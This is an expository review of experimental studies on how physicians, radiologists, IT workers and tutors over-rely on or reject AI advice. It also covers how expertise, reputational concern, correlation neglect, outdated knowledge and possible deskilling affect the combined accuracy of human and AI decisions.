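In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI breaking down. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier validation, but it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten cases, the researchers also showed the sound wave from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

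The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI, and in the other three they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. The last block gives an unusually clean measure of over-reliance because there were only two possible answers and the AI's was always wrong. Every mistake therefore meant that the physician ended up agreeing with the AI, which puts *o* at 0.42.

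Half the participants had to classify each sound themselves before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise. The researchers expected this to protect them. But in the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Scores varied widely and each group had only 24 people, so the 12.5-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points. Forming a view first showed no sign of helping, though the gap is too uncertain to conclude that it does harm.

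The first answers in this group were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so the recordings had not become harder. The mismatched picture cannot easily explain the fall either, because participants saw the same picture before and after the AI's answer. They had answered correctly and then changed their minds. Their confidence in their first answers declined even though those answers were no worse, and it declined sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians who disagreed with the AI doubted themselves before they doubted the AI.

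Deferring to the AI was reasonable given what the physicians believed. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, the AI really is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right in about 86% of cases, so a physician who accepts the 96% figure should usually defer. The mistake is to keep accepting that figure as disagreements accumulate. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned a decline in reliability without prompting, and only 18 did so when asked directly whether the system had changed.

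The physicians in that trial had little basis for judging the AI except how often they disagreed with it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 223 physicians much better evidence, in two experiments with 105 and 118 participants. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half barely sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered. The drug worked no better in one group than in the other, so the labels were meaningless.

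| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Treated, "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, "barely sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "barely sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating (out of 100) | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the label led the average physician to leave about ten more patients untreated in one group than in the other. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so about five of those ten would have recovered with the drug but did not.

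Physicians who followed the labels also saw little of the evidence against them. The average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only three untreated, far too few to learn how that group fared without the drug. A shortage of untreated patients does not explain the ratings in the second experiment, where the average physician saw about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients recover at the same rate and still rated a useless drug as moderately effective.

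Vinas and colleagues concede that they cannot fully separate bias from reasonable deference. The physicians had no way of knowing whether anyone had validated the AI, and clinicians normally have good reason to respect an official classification. The effectiveness ratings are harder to defend on these grounds than the treatment decisions, because the patients' outcomes were there to be used. An invented disease also removes everything a physician has learned about real ones. Members of the public had behaved in much the same way in an earlier version of the experiments, so medical training in general seems to offer little protection once specific knowledge of the disease is gone. (Participants joined through an online survey platform and reported their own profession.)

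Knowing about AI is not enough to spot its mistakes either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were offered diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT, which they could ignore. One group was offered ChatGPT's original suggestions. The other was offered suggestions into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

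Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9%, and those with partly flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a confidence interval from 8 to 20. The first group may have scored higher partly because it got good advice on the three altered cases, while the second group did not. The trial had no unaided group, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. It also cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse, because all the participants had taken the course.

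### Missing knowledge or missing attention?

A person can miss an AI's error because they lack the knowledge to recognise it or because they did not look. An employer needs to know which, because someone who lacks the knowledge needs teaching or a different job, while someone who has it may only need more time per case. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites research that found that gaps in knowledge and biases in thinking contributed about equally to diagnostic failure, and that training aimed only at the biases had inconsistent results.

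Accuracy after advice cannot distinguish ignorance from inattention, because both produce the same wrong answer. It is more informative to ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. If the first answer is right, the person had the knowledge and used it, and any later error means they gave up a correct answer. By this test, the errors in the final block of the heart-sound trial came from a loss of confidence rather than ignorance or inattention. In REFINe, the kidney trial, physicians almost never gave up a correct diagnosis. The physicians in the heart-sound trial were less sure of themselves: on average they rated their confidence between "somewhat" and "fairly" confident, and almost half the sample had no professional experience. The weakness of this design is that it makes people examine the case for themselves. In a workplace where the AI's answer is already on the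 screen, some of them might never have formed a view.

Eye-tracking can detect inattention, and the best evidence of it here comes from a study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detect, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. On those mammograms, their eyes stopped at fewer points and for less time. Many of them presumably could have recognised the cancer, since sensitivity was much higher without the AI's false reassurance.

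False alarms test something other than attention, because a marker on the image sends every reader to the same place. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a small experiment in which nine readers examined brain scans where an AI had marked some harmless variations in the arteries as aneurysms, or bulges in the vessel wall. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%, probably because they knew enough to tell a harmless variant from an aneurysm once they looked at it.

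Together with the eye-tracking result, this suggests that expertise protects people better against an AI's false alarms than against its omissions. The aneurysm experiment had only 30 readings per experience group, so a larger study should test this, ideally by showing the same readers both kinds of error.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who changed a mammogram's grade gave a fairly even mix of reasons. Sometimes the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, sometimes they trusted it more than their own first judgement, and sometimes the reason was unclear. When they changed only their confidence in the grade, the main reason was trust in the AI. People are not always good judges of their own motives, but these answers make a single cause unlikely.

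Knowledge and attention are also hard to separate because people use what they know to decide where to look. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, bad advice was especially harmful on two X-rays where the correct diagnosis depended on areas that physicians often neglect, behind the heart and at the top of the lungs. A physician who knows that these areas are often missed will check them regardless of the advice, but one who doesn't may study the image for just as long and still miss the abnormality.

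### Planted errors and ordinary ones

Studies that measure how people handle wrong advice have to include some, and they usually include a lot. A quarter of the advice was wrong in the chest X-ray experiment, 30% in the main part of the mammography experiment, and half in the heart-sound trial and the altered arm of the ChatGPT trial. The lay part of the skin study is an exception, because its error rate of one in six was close to the AI's real rate on such images.

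The overall losses in these experiments therefore cannot be applied to a working hospital. If the 14-point gap in the trial by Qazi and colleagues came entirely from the three altered cases, each error lowered the score by about 28 points on the case where it occurred. An AI that made comparable errors in one case out of 20 would lower the average score by about 1.4 points. That loss is small compared with the benefit of good advice in the other 19 cases, although the error may seriously harm the one patient it affects.

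This calculation assumes that people catch rare errors as often as common ones, but they may well catch them less often. Someone who has seen the AI be right 200 times in a row has less reason to check the next answer than a participant who has just watched it fail. Schlicker and colleagues note that malfunctions are especially hard to detect after a system has performed flawlessly. So *o* could rise as errors become rarer, and short experiments full of errors would then underestimate it.

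Planted errors may also fall on easier cases than real errors do. A researcher can attach a wrong answer to a case that most physicians would find easy, whereas a real AI tends to fail on difficult cases, which the person may find difficult too. Experiments with planted errors probably exaggerate how often AI leads people to abandon a right answer, and they may also exaggerate how often people can catch a real AI's errors.

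## Why do experienced people reject correct advice?

Experience makes people better at judging an AI's advice, but it can also make them less willing to take it. When this reluctance outweighs their better judgment, the most senior staff gain less from an accurate AI than less experienced colleagues do. Overconfidence is part of the reason for the reluctance, but experienced people also expect to be held responsible for mistakes. They often already know much of the evidence behind the AI's advice too, which makes it hard to decide how much weight to give it.

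### Ability and aversion

Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, describe two opposing effects of experience. It improves workers' ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones, though each further year adds less than the one before. It also increases their aversion, the reluctance to accept even a sound recommendation. The tool's net benefit rises as long as another year's gain in ability outweighs the added aversion, and then it falls. Workers with a moderate amount of experience should therefore gain the most.

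They tested this at a large Indian technology company, where IT support staff resolve "help tickets" such as a failed login. To resolve a ticket, a worker picks the right set of instructions from more than 7,000 and carries it out. A new tool listed the most likely sets of instructions for each ticket and could run whichever one the worker chose. The company gave 153 workers four tickets to resolve by hand and, in most cases, the same four to resolve with the tool. The tool's first suggestion was right for 90% of tickets, but nobody told the workers this.

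| IT experience | Change in tickets resolved with the tool | Same, first encounter with each ticket only |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 years | −21 points | −29 points |
| 3 to 6 years | +16 points | −1 point |
| 6 to 9 years | +20 points | +21 points |
| More than 9 years | −5 points | +5 points |

The last column excludes tickets that a worker had already seen in the other format. Its estimates are less precise because it uses about half the data, but they suggest that the gain is reliable only for workers with six to nine years of experience. The results for the most experienced group are indistinguishable from zero in both columns.

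Across all levels of experience, workers chose the right instructions for 79.6% of tickets. They would have been right for 90.2% if they had always taken the first suggestion. They rejected a correct suggestion on 14.2% of tickets and replaced a wrong one on 3.6%, so *u*, the rate of under-reliance, was 0.16 and *o*, the rate of over-reliance, was 0.63. (The tool could not have resolved the tickets unaided, because somebody still had to check details such as the server address.)

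The least and most experienced workers both ignored correct suggestions, usually by handing the ticket back to be resolved by hand later. The least experienced handed back hard tickets, which took colleagues of the same grade nine minutes longer on average than the tickets the least experienced attempted. In interviews, they said they did not know enough to judge the suggestions. They also thought resolving a ticket by hand would be easier than repairing the damage if the tool was wrong. They had no clear idea how accurate the tool was, or how accurate they were themselves.

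The most experienced workers handed back tickets that were no harder than the ones they attempted, so difficulty does not explain why they handed them back. They told Allen and Choudhury that a bare label such as "Start AWS Cluster" gave them too little information, and that they knew how a change to one system could disrupt another. On the tickets that people did attempt, success with the tool rose steadily with experience, as the theory predicts once aversion is removed. This result narrowly misses statistical significance when the analysis accounts for differences between individuals.

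The experiment has limits. Nobody can assign years of experience at random, and the session lasted only four hours. All the workers were between 23 and 35, so even the most experienced had only ten to fifteen years of experience, and the results may not apply to people with thirty. Fear of losing their jobs is an unlikely explanation, though, since workers described the tickets as menial and welcomed the tool.

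### Distrust of algorithms, or of advice in general?

Experts often discount advice from people as well as from machines, so "algorithm aversion" is not always a specific dislike of machines. Allen and Choudhury cite an experiment in *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) in which laypeople gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's. National security professionals working for the US government heavily discounted both, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) found that people who knew a lot about baseball used a helpful decision rule less than people who knew little, and made worse judgments.

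One explanation is that people can inspect their own reasons but not their adviser's, so their own opinion seems better supported. This effect is stronger for experts, who have more reasons to inspect. It is also stronger when the adviser is an algorithm that gives no reasons at all, because an expert can easily suppose that it has missed something important. Sometimes it has, but the feeling of knowing something extra is a poor guide to whether that knowledge would change the answer.

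People may even become averse to AI advice without being better at the task themselves. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 laypeople to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. The AI's advice was right 80% of the time. Without AI, the two groups did about equally well, with tutors right in 69.6% of cases and laypeople in 71.4%. The tutors were 22 years old on average, and everyone had just taken the same short training module, so "professional" describes the tutors better than "expert".

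Averaged over the four conditions with AI, the tutors turned 18% of the AI's correct answers into errors, compared with 11% for the laypeople. They also accepted fewer of its mistakes (70% compared with 80%). But the AI gave four correct answers for every wrong one, so the tutors' greater caution lost them more correct answers than it gained. Their accuracy with AI was 71.6%, compared with 75.5% for the laypeople, and both groups were less accurate than the AI alone.

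*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest picture of ability and aversion together. Three professors and ten residents, who are doctors in specialist training, diagnosed 100 images of eardrums alone and then, three months later, with the answers of an AI that was right on 95 of them. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published counts, which narrow the residents' results to a small range.

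| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |
| Accepted the AI's answer when it differed from their first diagnosis | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Correct AI answers turned into errors | 9% | 4–5% | 11% |
| AI errors corrected | 73% | 56–68% | 32–40% |

The professors corrected the largest share of the AI's errors but finished below the senior residents, because the AI made few errors to correct. The senior residents knew enough to catch a good share of its mistakes and rejected few of its correct answers. The junior residents did badly at both. When the AI's answer differed from their first diagnosis, doctors across all grades were right 95.9% of the time if they accepted it, but only 31.7% of the time if they rejected it.

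Aversion does not fully explain the professors' losses. Together they overrode 27 correct AI answers, and in about half of these cases the professor's own diagnosis three months earlier had matched the AI's. Yi and colleagues attribute these reversals to the ordinary variation in how one doctor reads the same image on different days. The comparison is also fragile because it includes only three professors and five AI errors. The two doctors whose labels defined the right answers had also labelled the AI's training images, which probably makes the AI look more accurate than it is.

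The evidence from Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, rests on very few decisions. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, had 22 endoscopists look for early cancer and precancerous growths in videos, with and without AI. In 16% of decisions, the endoscopist ended up wrong although the AI was right. Roser and colleagues report that experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis despite correct AI advice. But that happened only 11 times, five times among experts and six among non-experts.

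Across all cases in which the AI was right, experts and non-experts finished with a wrong diagnosis about equally often, in 46 of 240 cases and 119 of 640 cases respectively (about 19% each). When their first diagnosis was wrong and the AI was right, experts corrected themselves in 28% of cases and non-experts in 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In interviews, endoscopists often could not say why they had ignored the AI, except that it "did not feel right".

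By the published counts, always following the AI would have raised accuracy from 74.5% to 85.1%, or by about 11 points. Roser and colleagues suggest that it would have made about 16% more decisions correct, but the gain would have been smaller because the endoscopists were right in 55 cases in which the AI was wrong.

### Giving the AI too little weight, and counting evidence twice

A person can also partly accept an AI's advice and still use it badly. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 227 professional radiologists, who estimated the probability that a patient's chest X-ray showed each of several abnormalities. The researchers independently varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. In two of the three versions of the experiment, radiologists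 judged the same patients with and without the AI. The researchers measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five chest specialists, since many of these conditions have no definitive test.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Those who saw its predictions moved their assessments towards them, but their accuracy did not improve on average because gains and losses cancelled out. Accuracy rose when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and fell when the AI was unsure. It also rose for radiologists who were uncertain, and fell for those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

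To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists combine the two opinions. The model uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

log(final odds) = *b* × (strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

Someone who weighs everything correctly has *b* = *d* = 1. In the version that fitted best, radiologists gave their own view nearly full weight (*d* = 0.88) but gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved (*b* = 0.26). Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 50%, and the AI's prediction should multiply the odds by nine, raising the chance to 90%. With *b* = 0.26, the radiologist raises it only to about 64%.

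Underweighting cannot explain why the AI sometimes made radiologists worse. Agarwal and colleagues prove that someone whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight always moves in the right direction, just not far enough. The harm requires a second mistake, the correlation neglect described earlier, in which radiologists double-count evidence from the X-ray that they and the AI have both looked at.

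Correlation neglect can make a person adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition and the AI predicts a 30% chance for this patient. Taken alone, that prediction should raise a radiologist's estimate. But if the radiologist has noticed a shadow that usually leads the AI to predict 60%, a prediction of 30% should lower it. A radiologist who forgets that the AI's prediction already reflects the shadow will raise it instead. The radiologists made this kind of error when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%. On average they raised their probabilities, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

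Amin and colleagues give an example that shows how large the error can be. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. In a million patients, the doctor flags 700 who are ill and 9,990 who are healthy, so a flagged patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the doctor's, the AI also flags 490 of those 700 and about 100 of those 9,990. A patient flagged by both then has an 83.1% chance of being ill.

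Now suppose the doctor and the AI read the same scan, and whatever misleads one often misleads the other. Say the AI flags 85% of the ill patients the doctor flagged and half of the healthy patients the doctor flagged. Both then flag 595 ill patients and 4,995 healthy ones, so a patient flagged by both has a 10.6% chance of being ill. A doctor who ignores the overlap still believes the chance is 83%, and may start a treatment that nearly nine in ten of these patients do not need.

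Amin and colleagues measure the overlap by λ, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. In their model, people estimate a quantity, and the loss is the average squared error. Let τ₀ be the amount of information in general background knowledge, τ_H the amount in the person's own evidence and τ_A the amount in the AI's, and let *T* be the sum of the three. (Each amount is a precision, the inverse of a variance.) The loss is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) for the person alone and 1/(τ₀ + τ_A) for the AI alone. For a person who uses the AI but ignores the overlap, it is:

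1/*T* + 2λτ_A/*T*²

The second term is the price of the overlap. With τ₀ = τ_H = 1 and λ = 0.6, the losses are:

| Information in the AI's advice (τ_A) | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.800 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 1.50 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.400 |

A weak AI makes this person's decisions slightly worse, while an AI as well informed as they are improves them. A stronger AI makes better decisions alone than with the person. When λ is below one half, even a weak AI helps, because more than half of its information is new to the person.

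Someone with more experience probably has more of the AI's evidence already, so the advice is worth less to them than to a beginner. Amin and colleagues prove that this holds in their model even for a person who combines the evidence perfectly. Experts therefore have a sound reason to give an AI less weight than novices do. It does not seem to be reason enough for what the radiologists did. When Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of their model in which radiologists allow correctly for the overlap, *b* was still only 0.53. (That version also fitted the data less well.)

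The radiology experiment gives little evidence that seniority itself is the problem. About half the radiologists did better with the AI and half did worse. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis in which Yu and colleagues (2024) found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would gain. They also cite Martin (2026), who found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own ability more accurately.

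### Answering for the decision, and being seen to need help

The senior IT workers Allen and Choudhury interviewed kept bringing up what would happen if the tool was wrong. If a set of instructions brought down an important server, they would have to explain why they had run it. One said that an inexperienced employee "will never think like that". Laboratory experiments rarely capture this motive, because participants don't have to answer to anyone for getting a made-up case wrong. A worker who rejects good advice and solves the problem more slowly by hand may never have to explain the delay, so rejecting advice can be sensible for the worker even when the company loses more than it gains.

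People may also worry about how relying on an AI makes them look. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork to sort images into categories. They answered first, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. A human resources specialist would review their results and help decide which 30% to invite back at double the pay. The specialist saw how accurate each worker was and, for some workers, also how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

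Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their reliance was private and in 26.2% when it was visible. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They were no choosier about which recommendations to accept. They spent two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. On these figures, they gave about 63 fewer correct answers for every 100 switches they avoided.

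This happened even though Almog had told everyone that the specialist would judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be in another session with the same AI. Telling them that the specialist knew about their good track record made no difference. To find out what they feared, Almog let the workers choose which of their qualities a public review on their profile would emphasise. The share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled when the review would also show whether they had used the AI more or less than average.

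Their fear seems justified. Almog later asked some of the workers to rate others, and paid these raters according to how accurate the person they were paired with was. The raters still marked people down for relying on the AI, and three extra switches lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

The effect of visibility was similar at all levels of experience on the platform, so it does not by itself explain why experts would reject more advice than beginners. It may still matter more to senior professionals, whose standing depends on their judgement. Almog cites findings that physicians thought less of the clinical skills of colleagues who relied on generative AI, and that judges changed their use of algorithmic recommendations when public scrutiny increased. No experiment covered here has tested whether consultants mind being seen to follow an AI more than trainees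 do.

### When the expert is right to refuse

Experts also catch errors that others miss. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In the ear study, the professors corrected 11 of the 15 wrong answers they saw, and the junior residents corrected at most 10 of 25. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists' own assessments contained useful information that the AI's predictions did not. An ideal combination of the two would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, while the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI never received, improved radiologists' accuracy, but seeing the AI's predictions did not.

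Whether this is worth the extra rejections depends mainly on the AI's accuracy, *a*. Suppose an expert corrects a larger share of the AI's errors than a less experienced colleague does, by a margin Δ*c*, but also spoils a larger share of its correct answers, by a margin Δ*u*. The expert is the better partner if (1 − *a*)Δ*c* > *a*Δ*u*, or:

*a* < Δ*c*/(Δ*c* + Δ*u*)

The tutors had a margin of 10 points in corrections and 7.3 in spoiled answers, so they would have done better than the laypeople with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time. For the professors and the senior residents in the ear study, the break-even point is somewhere between 53% and 77%, far below the AI's 95%. Compared with the junior residents, the professors had the advantage at any level of accuracy, since they corrected more errors and spoiled no more correct answers. (These figures assume that people would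 behave the same way with a worse AI, when in fact they would probably trust it less.)

Allen and Choudhury suggest that years in a job add little ability where it is hard to tell what caused an outcome, as in geopolitical forecasting. An IT worker, by contrast, can usually see whether a fix has worked and learn from it. Where experience adds little ability, aversion to advice overtakes ability after fewer years, which may be why the national security professionals did so badly.

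An expert's caution can also be worthwhile when accepting a bad recommendation is much worse than rejecting a good one. In the IT experiment, workers rejected about four correct suggestions for every wrong one they replaced. If rejecting a good suggestion only delays a ticket by half an hour, and accepting a bad one can take down a company-wide server, four delays may do less harm than the risk of one outage. The experiment counted every unresolved ticket as the same loss, so it may have made the most cautious workers look worse than they were.

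## What happens when a person's knowledge or skill is out of date?

An expert's objection to an AI's advice is useful only if the expert's knowledge is still correct. Doctors who trained longer ago tend to know less about current treatments, though it is unclear how often this leads them to overrule good advice from an AI. Skills may also fade when an AI takes over the work that kept them in practice, but the two most informative studies, both of colonoscopy, had conflicting results. Finally, people can hold outdated beliefs about the AI itself, so an update that makes the AI more accurate can make their decisions less accurate. Experiments suggest that many people are slow to revise their beliefs about an AI's accuracy.

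### Knowledge of the field

Unlike a novice, someone with outdated knowledge has an answer of their own and remembers why it used to be right. Suppose a doctor learned to give heart-attack patients the drug lidocaine preventively, a practice that trials later discredited. If an AI leaves lidocaine out of a treatment plan, the doctor may think this is a mistake and add it back, which raises *u*, the rate of under-reliance. If the AI learned from old textbooks and recommends lidocaine too, the doctor will see nothing wrong. This raises *o*, the rate of over-reliance.

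Outdated knowledge is common among doctors. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, gathered 62 sets of results on how knowledge or quality of care varies with a doctor's age or years in practice. In 32 of them (52%), more experienced doctors did worse on every measure, and in another 13 they did worse on some. Thirteen showed no association, two showed a peak in mid-career, and only two showed more experienced doctors doing better.

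All 12 studies that tested knowledge found that older or longer-serving doctors knew less. In one, doctors under 40 were more likely to believe in heart-attack treatments that save lives, such as aspirin, and less likely to believe in discredited ones, such as preventive lidocaine. One of the studies of practice found that older doctors had more than three times the odds of recommending colon cancer screening that contradicted national guidelines.

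Choudhry and colleagues counted results without estimating an average effect, so the typical gap may be small. Surveys that compare doctors of different ages at one point in time cannot show whether the older ones fell behind or knew less from the start. The review ends in June 2004, when looking up a current guideline took more effort than it does now.

*Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, 2017) examined whether older doctors' patients are more likely to die. The study compared 18,854 hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating hospital inpatients, across 736,537 admissions of people aged 65 or over. Work shifts determined which doctor a patient got, so older doctors were unlikely to have received sicker patients. Within the same hospital, 10.8% of patients died within 30 days when their doctor was under 40, 11.1%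 when the doctor was in their forties, and more when the doctor was older still.

According to Clinical Edge's *Does Physician Age Impact Elderly Patient Outcomes?*, physicians who treated large numbers of patients were an exception to this pattern. Frequent practice may keep a doctor's knowledge current, but struggling doctors may also cut back their hours, and an observational study cannot easily distinguish these explanations. For surgeons, the meta-analysis *Association between surgeon age and postoperative complications/mortality* found that older surgeons' patients had 14% higher mortality than middle-aged surgeons' patients, with no clear difference in major complications. Deaths are a poor test of knowledge because stamina, eyesight and dexterity also change with age.

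None of this research involved AI, and it does not show how often outdated training makes someone overrule advice that matches current guidelines. The experiments in which experienced people rejected correct AI advice do not show this either, because they did not test whether anyone was following an outdated rule. Experience also makes people less willing to take advice in general, so senior doctors could reject advice often for reasons unrelated to outdated knowledge.

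A study that isolated the effect would need some cases in which the recommended treatment had changed on a known date and others in which it had not. Its participants would include doctors who trained before the changes and doctors who trained after them. The researchers would test beforehand which treatment each doctor believed to be current, and record the doctor's own answer before showing the AI's. They could then compare how often each group overruled correct advice:

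| Correct advice overruled (invented figures) | Guideline has changed | Guideline has not changed |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors trained before the change | 20% | 12% |
| Doctors trained after the change | 9% | 8% |

In this example, a guideline change raises the rejection rate by 8 points among doctors who trained before it and by 1 point among doctors who trained after it. Outdated knowledge could explain the 7-point difference. The 4-point gap between the groups where no guideline has changed reflects general reluctance or some other difference between them. Independent judges would also have to decide which overrides were mistakes, because a doctor can have a good reason to depart from a guideline for a particular patient.

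### Practised skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

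Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the AI switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. Detection without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 60 patients in every 1,000.

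In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The AI raised their detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used it, but had no measurable effect on the rate of the six experienced endoscopists. After the AI was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its rate before AI.

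| | Budzyń and colleagues (Poland) | Pedersen and colleagues (Norway) |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| When unaided performance was measured | On AI-free days, with AI in use on other days | After the AI was gone |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
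| Detection before and after | 28.4% → 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3% → 27.2%; inexperienced: 31.9% → 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, after against before (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76–1.12); inexperienced: 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

(An odds ratio below 1 means that endoscopists were less likely to find something afterwards.)

The main weakness of the Polish study is that other things changed in those months besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its colorectal screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the period before AI was introduced and 1,382 in the period after, including those done with AI. Busier endoscopists may have spent less time looking. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on withdrawal time,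 the time spent inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument out, which can strongly affect detection. The patients also differed somewhat between the periods. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

The results on days *with* AI give another reason for doubt. In the same three months, endoscopists using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also less than the 28.4% they had found before the AI was introduced, though this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If the endoscopists had lost only their unaided vigilance, and the AI made up for it, their detection rate with AI should have been well above 28.4%. Perhaps the new patients had fewer adenomas, or every examination had become more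 hurried. A loss of attention that the AI did not make up for would also fit the figures.

The decline was also uneven. The detection rate of the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The centre with the highest initial rate had the largest drop, 12 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that some of this could be regression to the mean, in which a few unusually good months are followed by ordinary ones.

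Even if the AI did cause the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. The endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and Budzyń and colleagues argue that such people's skills would not change much in a few months for unrelated reasons. By the same argument, they are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. More plausibly, they got used to the AI's prompts and searched less carefully without them. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that the endoscopists became less motivated and less focused, and they cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less when an AI was marking polyps.

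Pedersen and colleagues reconcile the two results by suggesting that a lapse of attention might disappear once people know they are working without AI again. The Polish endoscopists were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The explanation is reasonable, but the Norwegian study did not test it, because nobody measured unaided performance during the AI phase.

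Nor does the Norwegian study rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. For all 13 together, it includes a fall of up to about 4 points. There are other gaps:

- Three of the seven inexperienced endoscopists did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase. They had below-average detection rates, so their absence accounts for most of the apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3%.
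- For the inexperienced group, about 17 months passed between the first phase and the last. They should have improved in that time anyway, and ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.
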